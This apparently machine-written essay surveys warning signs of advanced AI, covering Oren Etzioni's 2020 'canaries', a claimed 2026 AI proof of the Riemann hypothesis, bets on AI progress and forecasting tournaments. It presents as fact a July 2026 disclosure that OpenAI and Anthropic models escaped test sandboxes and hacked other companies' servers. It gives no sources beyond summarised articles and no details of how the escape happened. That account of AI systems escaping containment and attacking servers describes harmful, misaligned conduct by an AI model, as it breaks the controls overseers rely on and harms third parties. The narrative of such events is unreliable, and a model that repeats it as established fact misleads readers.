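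The evidence is stronger if more people named the hypothesis beforehand. Yudkowsky's adverse selection argument is that whichever impressive tasks machines happen to master first are likely to be easier than they looked. As he now points out, most of this objection doesn't apply to a problem that people singled out decades ago. More of it applies if only a few people singled out that problem from among many famous ones.

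Some commentators suggested that the problem must have been easier than expected. Forecasts had been far off. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus for a solution was 2035, and a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accepted the point in a reply quoted by Häggström, but said that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. This is a good answer, because deciding that a task was easy after all lowers your estimate of the machine's ability but should also make you less sure that other tasks are hard.

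### What people said after the proof

Sutherland rebuilt the proof on his own computer. *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance of anything "fishy" at "approximately zero". He had named the sign himself, and he helped confirm that it had appeared. These comments were about whether the proof was correct, not whether the machine was dangerous. He hadn't broken a promise, because his remark over coffee about an AI he wouldn't want to meet didn't commit him to anything.

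Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry and a co-author of the paper on the defeat of the Winograd schemas, rebuked an OpenAI employee in 2024 for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann Hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but likened it to Deep Blue's victory, a special-purpose feat that didn't generalise to much else. He stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months. He also argued that computers can check mathematical proofs but not most work in medicine or business, and noted that he had predicted in 2024 that AI would gain most where such checking was possible.

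That last argument passes the test because it was available beforehand. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. Alpöge also wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument about checking doesn't really answer Yudkowsky's warning, which is about AI research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, allows that we might end up with models that solve the hardest mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Such models could still be dangerous if improving AI turns out to be more like mathematics than planning a wedding.

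The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had mocked the hype around AI by saying it would have AI "proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026". AI did prove the hypothesis that year. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Buzzard's complaint after the proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

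Before any machine succeeded, mathematicians already wanted proofs they could understand. James Maynard of Oxford had told Scientific American that he would be thrilled by a proof from an alien, God or an AI, provided he could understand it. So it is fair for them to be disappointed by a proof that nobody can yet read. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that gives people insight, so the AI's work doesn't count as one. This redefines the trigger after a machine has met it. The new definition also has no bearing on the warning, since a machine that finds arguments too long for us to follow is hardly less worrying than one that explains its arguments.

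Within a week of the announcement, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI lacked real creativity because it had never *posed* a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts and adds that no current AI could meet the new standard, because a question takes years to become famous and AI had been doing independent mathematical research for less than a year.

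Aaronson also named a successor to the Riemann hypothesis, but without discounting the proof. He wrote that P versus NP was now the "Final Boss" of mathematics, as he had always thought it should be, and he stopped assuming it would remain unsolved. Mowshowitz reports that the odds on one prediction market of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which he considers an overreaction. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, wrote that people would remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental pursuits.

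The Association for Human Mathematics called for urgent democratic oversight of AI companies in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although it also complained that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. Häggström had said at a seminar in September 2025 that he would bet on AI to solve the problem. After the proof was announced, he wrote that it frightened him because it suggested how little time was left to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence. A week later he urged his readers to join a march in Stockholm on 5 December against the AI race.

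## Oren Etzioni's 2020 list of warning signs

In February 2020, MIT Technology Review published Oren Etzioni's article *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, which listed developments that would warn us superintelligence was near. He called them "canaries", after the birds that coal miners took underground because bad air would kill a bird before a person. Etzioni came closer to saying in advance when people should start to worry than benchmark makers do, who publish a score and leave others to decide what to do about it. He was a computer scientist then running the Allen Institute for AI, a research centre in Seattle, and he thought that talk of AI destroying humanity distracted people from problems such as unemployment and unfair credit scoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, soon reprinted the whole article with his objections in *Response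 to Oren Etzioni* (2020).

Etzioni had earlier used a survey of experts to argue against researchers who were worried about AI. According to MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he designed the survey so that many respondents would naturally answer "more than 25 years" when asked about superintelligence. He then called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that even the best-known worriers saw no threat. The 2020 list was a fairer way to argue because events could provide evidence against his view.

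### What Etzioni committed himself to

The article quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni wrote, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct." He added that if a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design robust off-switches and to decide which red lines AI must not cross.

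Etzioni wrote of "a canary" collapsing, so any one of the signs would trigger the response. By his account, Ng's dismissal would then no longer be entirely correct, and "we" would start building off-switches and drawing red lines. He didn't say who "we" were or set a deadline.

In Stanford HAI's October 2020 interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, Etzioni also described the signs as "trip wires". He said that if they happened, AI was a lot closer than people had thought, but that otherwise the danger remained hypothetical and was decades or even centuries away.

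Etzioni ruled out two popular candidates for warning signs beforehand. He excluded games such as Go for the reason he gave about AlphaGo. He excluded the Turing test because a machine that passed it would already be human-level AI, so the warning would come too late. His four signs were meant to appear earlier.

### Machines that set their own learning problems

The first sign was "the automatic formulation of learning problems". Etzioni thought the name "machine learning" was misleading, like saying that baby penguins fish when their parents catch the fish and feed it to them. Engineers in 2020 chose the problem, collected and labelled the examples, and wrote the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the machine's answers are. The machine did only what he called the last mile, finding statistical patterns in the data. A person learning to drive, by contrast, decides to work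 on parallel parking, notices that the angle was wrong, and tries again.

Even Kokotajlo agreed that machines probably wouldn't do this within ten years. Six years later, they do some of it. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a model can lead research without choosing the question. Google DeepMind reported in October that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. The two companies measured different things, but people were still involved in most of the work at both.

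This sign is partly met, and how close it is to being fully met depends on which of Etzioni's descriptions you use. In the Stanford interview he listed mostly technical steps, such as labelling data and writing the loss function, and AI agents can now carry these out. But in the article he began with a motive, a teenager's wish to drive in order to be independent of their parents. Today's research agents usually start from a goal someone gave them. If the sign includes wanting to learn something for one's own reasons, it is much further from being met, and a machine that met it would be alarming for that reason alone.

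### Self-driving cars

Etzioni's second sign was "human-level driving". He wrote that AI could fail catastrophically in unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. He also said that companies should deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, but that deploying them would not count as the sign.

That qualification matters because the safety figures are now very good. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of this driving, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo made the comparison itself, but American regulators require companies to report such crashes, so outsiders can check much of the underlying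 data.

Unusual situations still cause trouble for Waymo's driverless taxis. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights and left many of its taxis stuck in the street. The taxis also drive only in areas Waymo has prepared, and remote staff can guide them, whereas a person with a licence can drive through an unfamiliar town in the snow.

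Self-driving cars have met this sign if "human-level" means crashing no more often than people do on the roads where the cars operate, but not if it means driving wherever people can. Etzioni's remark about limited cars suggests he meant the second, so this sign is also partly met. He could have avoided the dispute by specifying the roads, the weather and the crash rate.

### AI doctors

Etzioni's AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and approach a human doctor's abilities "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances". He excluded reading medical images because software in 2020 could already read some of them better than people.

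AI has done well at interviewing patients. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Google tested its medical chatbot AMIE against 20 primary-care doctors in text consultations with actors playing patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But the doctors were not used to working by text chat, and actors following a script present few unanticipated circumstances.

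Regulators allow much narrower uses. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah had begun letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah was already letting another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

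This sign is not met as Etzioni worded it, because no AI has shown that it can do most of a doctor's job. But the pilots are weak evidence of how far off that ability is. *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020), a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that developers might build AI with such abilities but be unable to deploy it because of safety concerns. Anyone watching only for licensed AI doctors could therefore notice the capability years late.

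### A substantive conversation

Etzioni based his fourth sign on limited versions of the Turing test. He had tried a version of Levesque's trophy sentence on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which answered, "I don't know that one." He wrote that it was hard to believe a machine was about to take over the world when it couldn't work out what "it" meant. The sign would be Alexa holding "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". The trophy sentence was already an outdated example, since research systems had largely mastered such sentences by then.

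Machines have met this trigger. Current language models can discuss a legal contract or a mathematical proof for hours and answer detailed follow-up questions, and Amazon rebuilt Alexa around such models in 2025. Etzioni gave a more precise standard in the Stanford interview, where he said he would begin a Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the exam's reading and writing section and 700 on mathematics. By then the exam no longer had a standard essay, but few people would doubt that GPT-4 could write a coherent one. So the fourth sign had appeared by 2023, three years after the article.

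Etzioni could repeat an objection he made in 2020. He said then that GPT-3 couldn't understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old, and that calculating the probability of the next word wasn't understanding. Later models still produce text one piece at a time, so he could say the same about them. But he had defined the sign by what the machine could do in conversation. He also suggested in the interview that machines might reach intelligence by a different route from people, as a Boeing 747 flies without being like a bird. So he would need more than the fact that the models predict the next word to deny that the sign had appeared.

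### What Etzioni has said since

In October 2020 Etzioni said that the canaries "haven't yet fallen". He does not seem to have published any assessment of the list since then. His general comments about AI have been mixed.

His University of Washington page lists a 2022 article whose title says that AI's progress "isn't the same as creating human intelligence in machines". His 2020 article had called AI programs "idiots savants", each of which people had to build separately. But in GeekWire's *NY Times vs Microsoft*, a podcast retrospective on 2023, he said the biggest surprise was the emergence of general tools, where previously "you had to redo it all from scratch" for each new application. He credited these tools with a "somewhat limited but very real intelligence". He was openly and fairly correcting one of his main reasons for thinking human-level AI was far away, though he didn't connect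 this, at least in that passage, to whether people should now worry.

In early 2026, Etzioni still resisted the more dramatic descriptions of AI. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he rejected the idea that AI agents were a new digital species and called them "power tools, but still tools". An agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one, so he thought reliability was "still a ways off". This is a serious reason to doubt that human-level AI has arrived, but a weaker reason to ignore the warning signs, because he had chosen signs that would appear before human-level AI.

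He faced a more direct test that July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing, and hacked other companies' servers. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. Etzioni found the break-ins entirely predictable. According to GeekWire's summary of his column *Murphy's Law of AI*, he argued that better alignment, the training of an AI's goals and behaviour, wouldn't prevent the next break-in. He wanted developers to limit what an agent can access.

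In October he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* he had criticised at the start of the 2020 article. Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether OpenAI's breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

Limits on access come close to the red lines that Etzioni had said people would draw once a sign appeared. He deserves credit for now arguing for part of the response he promised. But he seems to have been responding to the break-ins, three years after the fourth sign, and he never announced that one of his signs had appeared. Of the five outcomes described at the start, "forgotten" fits the list best. Nobody held him to it, though journalists have interviewed him regularly.

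### Would there be time to prepare?

Kokotajlo agreed that most of the signs would be good evidence that human-level AI was close, but objected that this made them useless for deciding when to begin preparing. An AI that could do a doctor's whole job would already have very general abilities. Either human-level AI would follow too soon to leave ample time, or the signs would not show that it was "around the corner", as Etzioni had said they would.

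Waiting is safe only if the time between the first sign and human-level AI is longer than the time needed to prepare. Etzioni estimated neither. Kokotajlo thought that preparation could take many years and that off-switches and red lines would not be enough. Writing as COVID-19 was spreading, he compared Etzioni's position to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic is already under way. A commenter added that some preparation is useful only if it comes very early. For example, if several lines of research could lead to human-level AI, people need to know which is safest before developers settle on one.

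Etzioni had tried to rebut this sort of argument in advance by comparing it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty justifies acting on a tiny probability. Kokotajlo replied that human-level AI was far more likely to arrive soon than a house was to burn down, and that people sensibly insure their houses. The reply works only if his estimate of the probability was right, but it shows that the disagreement was about an ordinary risk and didn't require infinite stakes.

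The best defence of Etzioni is that powerful technologies take a long time to change the world, even after they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case about AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing it with electricity and the internet. People have to turn an invention into products, test them, and reorganise their work around them. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, for example, and the cars still can't go everywhere. The Effective Altruism Forum summary adds that anyone who deploys self-driving cars and AI doctors must first have solved limited versions of the safety problem. Preparation would then happen along the way, and it might be better preparation because engineers would be working on real systems instead of guessing what future ones will look like.

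This defence works well for cars and medicine, where customers and regulators slow adoption, but less well for Etzioni's first sign. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them, and Anthropic's estimate rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If AI research speeds itself up, the sign he found most interesting could also leave the least time to act. This remains uncertain, because Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly.

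The fourth sign allows a partial check of whether a warning leaves ample time to prepare. It appeared by March 2023, and more than three years later the leading companies could not reliably keep their models inside a test environment. Etzioni could fairly answer that people had ample time and wasted it, but he had made the start of preparation depend on someone noticing a sign, and that was no one's job. In July 2026, signers of a statement quoted by Democracy Now! wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight, so they evidently didn't think they had plenty of it.

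### Deriving earlier signs from a map

A year after Etzioni's article, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for finding earlier warning signs by identifying the abilities on which many later achievements depend. Etzioni's four signs were finished achievements that he had chosen from his own experience.

Their method has three steps:

1. Ask experts which milestones stand between current AI and some important event.
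2. Draw a causal map, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A makes progress on B possible or easier.
3. Look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks that block the way to something important. These are the canaries.

One of their two illustrations was the use of AI to manipulate voters. Researchers would first ask people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. If the answer was that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot, language experts would then map the skills that a more convincing bot needs. The sign to watch would be the skill that made most of the others possible.

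The second illustration was AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts, from fields including computer science and neuroscience, had named the main limits of existing methods, and arrived at three candidate signs. The first was the ability to represent things as separate, abstract parts and recombine them, as you can put any name into "X is taller than Y". The second was flexible memory, and the third was the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as another person's intention.

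Such signs should give more warning than an AI doctor would, because they come earlier in the chain, but they are much harder to recognize. Experts could argue for years about whether a language model has flexible memory, while anyone can check whether a taxi has a driver. The map's arrows may also be wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone drew it themselves, without the group discussion their method calls for, and described it as "far from definitive". For example, they suggested that the first ability underpins grammar. GPT-3 was already writing grammatical English when their paper came out, so either that ability had appeared unnoticed or machines could master grammar without it.

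They considered mistakes more carefully than Etzioni did. They recommended setting a low bar for what counts as a canary, because a false alarm wastes some money and attention, while a missed sign could mean losing the chance to prepare. They also said more about how to respond. Researchers would track progress towards each sign, and when one appeared, citizens and experts would hold public discussions about what they want from the technology while they can still influence it. But they didn't propose requiring any particular body to hold these discussions or act on the results.

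Cremer and Whittlestone also warned that their method could speed up AI development. It maps the abilities that unlock the most progress so that governments know what to monitor, and developers could use the same map to decide what to work on next.

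## Bets and forecasts fixed in advance

Nobody held Etzioni to his list, because nobody stood to gain from doing so. A bet gives at least one person a reason to remember the prediction. It also makes both sides write down a trigger and a deadline before they know the outcome, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for the Turing test. But a bet usually commits the loser only to a payment. The loser can pay without changing their opinion, or change it before the payment is due.

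### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan graded ChatGPT's answers to one of his labour economics midterms as he would a student's. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, and he was only a little impressed. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI thought a D was remarkable. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalls that ten years earlier an AI could rarely give even a coherent answer to such a question. He challenged Caplan, who had won 24 public bets in a row, to bet on how AI would do on future exams.

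In *AI Bet!*, Caplan published the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan is to give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five of them. Because Caplan marks the exams, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out any exam that was flawed or unfairly marked.

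Caplan bet against AI because he thought at least 95% of new technologies are heavily oversold and deliver too little. A reader replied that anyone who follows this rule will nearly always be right but will miss every technology that changes the world.

Three months after the D, GPT-4 took the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reports giving it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even chance of an A or a B by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He suspected at first that the training data included his blog post with the answers, so he tried an exam from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. GPT-4 got the top mark, and Caplan declared "This is the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

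Even so, Caplan didn't concede, and the terms allow him to wait. He thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and inflation was reducing the real value of what he might have to repay. Luck does affect GPT-4's answers. Barnett had separately marked another GPT-4 attempt at the first midterm and given it 66, also an A, but GPT-4 answered "true" to one true-or-false question in one attempt and "false" in the other. By early 2025 a prediction market, listed on the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. Neither man seems to have announced a settlement, and the deadline is still two years away.

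Caplan changed his mind about AI's abilities long before he had to pay. He had compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria, but now called AI a true exception to his rule about hype. His opinion of what AI will do to the world changed much less. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan bet Barnett that world output would not exceed its previous peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a similar bet with Karnofsky, who expects AI to make things "extremely crazy". Caplan pays $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044. Otherwise he wins $1,000. At those stakes, the bet is worth taking only if he thinks the chance of having to pay is below one in six.

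This is consistent, because an AI could get an A in economics without changing the economy much. Neither man had said in advance what an A would imply beyond performance on Caplan's exams.

### Seven milestones

Barnett had been on the sceptical side of an earlier bet. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave AI a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu worried that this would lead to hasty action. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one would happen. They offered even odds for the period up to January 2026, or three to one in their own favour for the period up to January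 2030.

The table gives the seven events and what Barnett thought of each when he looked back.

| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run using over $10^{30}$ operations, or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would get there in time |
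| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Faulty programs could pass its tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than people had said |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away, at nearly human speed | Still a good prediction |
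| Tesla's self-driving software making under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. One staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and the other staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline. Several readers objected that the offer didn't contradict the post, because someone who sees a 30% chance of danger has no reason to accept the longer bet unless they think the milestones are at least 75% likely. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should have thought them very likely. He also admitted he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but had taken it because the odds were good.

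Another reader pointed out that people learn nothing from a bet until someone wins it, which could be dangerously late if the short timelines were right. In this case they learned sooner, because Barnett didn't wait to lose. A language model soon did unexpectedly well on MATH, so he downloaded the problems and found that many were easy. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. In March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, he conceded both bets and paid, although he didn't think he had technically lost yet. Besiroglu conceded that December. Three years after the offer, AI had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but the robot and Tesla conditions were still unmet.

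Barnett conceded with unusual honesty, writing that he was "quite shocked" at his own poor reasoning about almost every milestone. He also moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, a smaller change than some readers thought he should make. One reader argued that because he had lost a bet against danger in three to seven years, he should now expect danger in that time. Barnett answered that software could be very impressive for a long time before it transformed the world, because regulation or war might delay the change.

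He had said much the same when he offered the bet, so he didn't make this up after losing. But it means the seven milestones were never a good test of the claim he was disputing. In 2022 a reader asked what he and Besiroglu would recommend once machines passed the milestones, which the post didn't cover. Meanwhile, the person who raised the original alarm had retracted it as unconstructive and praised the bet as a better way to have the argument. The bet had helped to quiet the alarm, even though the person who raised it was more accurate about the milestones than the people who responded.

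### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2016 Yudkowsky, now known for expecting more from AI than most people do, bet several thousand dollars that AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol, and lost, as he said in a comment on Econlib (2017). By November 2021 he expected more from AI than Paul Christiano, who thought it would progress fairly smoothly and predictably. They looked for a near-term event on which their forecasts differed and settled on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

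They staked reputation in place of money, measured in bits. The winner's credit is the logarithm of how much more probability he gave to what happened:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\ \text{bit}\qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13\ \text{bits}$$

Yudkowsky would score one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would score about an eighth of a bit if none did. An observer who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano later thought this adjustment was too strong, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. Both had also thought a gold unlikely, so Yudkowsky would win only because he had given it a higher probability.

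Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his other beliefs, which is much rarer than betting. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to far greater abilities, from 30% to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds. Few of the other people in this history named a precise trigger and said in numbers how they would respond to it.

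Christiano also worked out the terms in detail before the 2025 contest. On the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he required an AI built before the contest, working within the students' time limit of four and a half hours a day. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. After the contest, Terence Tao warned that changes of this kind, several of which Christiano had already addressed, can turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist.

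In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Christiano confirmed the result. His other forecast held up, because neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem.

He doesn't seem to have published the new probabilities that he had said a gold might give him. They may have changed earlier. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems could already solve problems of this difficulty, so the medal was little news to people who had kept up. Forecasters had certainly been moving. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a series of median predictions for the first gold:

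| Date of forecast | Predicted year of gold |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

But Christiano's promise was relative to his 2022 beliefs. If he had taken in the news gradually, he should have reached roughly the same view, and he could have said so.

He was more forthcoming about why he had been wrong. He had competed in the Olympiad himself, and before the 2025 contest he called his first guesses a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast of his that looked most mistaken, so it was a poor sample of his judgement. He blamed bias for only part of the error, because mathematical progress had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

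*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a separate bet on the Olympiad and raises the question of how winning such bets could lead to "people actually updating". Christiano's method is a good answer, provided people publish the update as well as the promise.

### Marcus's open bets

Gary Marcus has offered bets on the sceptical side for years. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. To meet the test, an AI would have to do at least three of five tasks Marcus named, which included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't accept the bet.

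At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, anyone who thinks AI has less than a 91% chance of succeeding should take Marcus's side. Brundage's acceptance is therefore strong evidence that he expected AI to succeed, but Marcus could have accepted even if he thought success was likely.

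This bet is open too, and its outcome could depend on taste. Three of the ten tasks are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. An AI can fail only two tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of these three. The bet's panel of judges will probably need to decide whether a result such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

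Marcus hasn't tied his broader opinions to either bet. After the 2025 Olympiad he objected, fairly at the time, that OpenAI's claim to have used a general method, not one built for the contest, had only the company's word behind it. But he could lose to Brundage and still believe that language models are the wrong route to AGI, because neither man has said what the results on the ten tasks would show about that.

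### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The result of a single bet can depend on luck or on one badly chosen milestone. Tournaments reduce this problem by asking many people about many events. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran one from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups that took part: specialists in various risks, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants debated each other and forecast events from the next few years to the end of the century.

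By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI then achieved. QuALITY, in the table, is a test of understanding long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
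| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate. The superforecasters' general rule of betting on little change works well in most fields. It also worked in this tournament for green hydrogen and for capturing carbon dioxide from the air, where people overestimated progress. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

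In the same tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views about long-range risk.

That finding means nobody can yet use the scores to say which side of the argument about risk deserves more trust. It doesn't show whether people who were wrong about AI's progress later became more worried, because the tournament collected its risk estimates in 2022, before the results came in. A person can also be wrong about when AI would win Olympiad gold and right about extinction, or the reverse.

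### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that first surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016. It asked when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, such as folding laundry or writing simple Python code. In February 2023 a researcher scored the answers using the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

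$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be done by then, and the scorer counted ten. Their forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to be done 1.5 times as fast (0.29), so on this evidence their forecasts weren't biased toward being too early or too late.

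This was a modest success, though. Someone who had given every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that figure in 2016. The researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. The count of ten is also open to argument. The scorer decided that AI had not yet written a high-school essay that would get high marks, and readers disagreed. The researchers had also given AI a 90% chance of beating people at the game *Angry Birds*. It hadn't done so, probably because no leading company had seriously tried.

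The 2022 survey looks worse, because its respondents still said several tasks were about five years away, and ChatGPT could do them within months. One reader of the scoring exercise, who had been ready to believe in the experts' skill, concluded from this that the earlier result was luck.

In the next survey, in late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. For the full automation of every occupation, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. These two questions are nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart, so the dates deserve little trust. The change is easier to believe, because AI Impacts asked both questions the same way each time and both answers moved closer to the present.

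Different people answered each survey, so the change could partly reflect who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that returns to the same people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. A 60% chance over fifteen years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. The proof came about a year after the report. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) described the first repeat of a question from the panel's opening round. Repeating questions lets the institute track changes in individual forecasts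 as well as averages.

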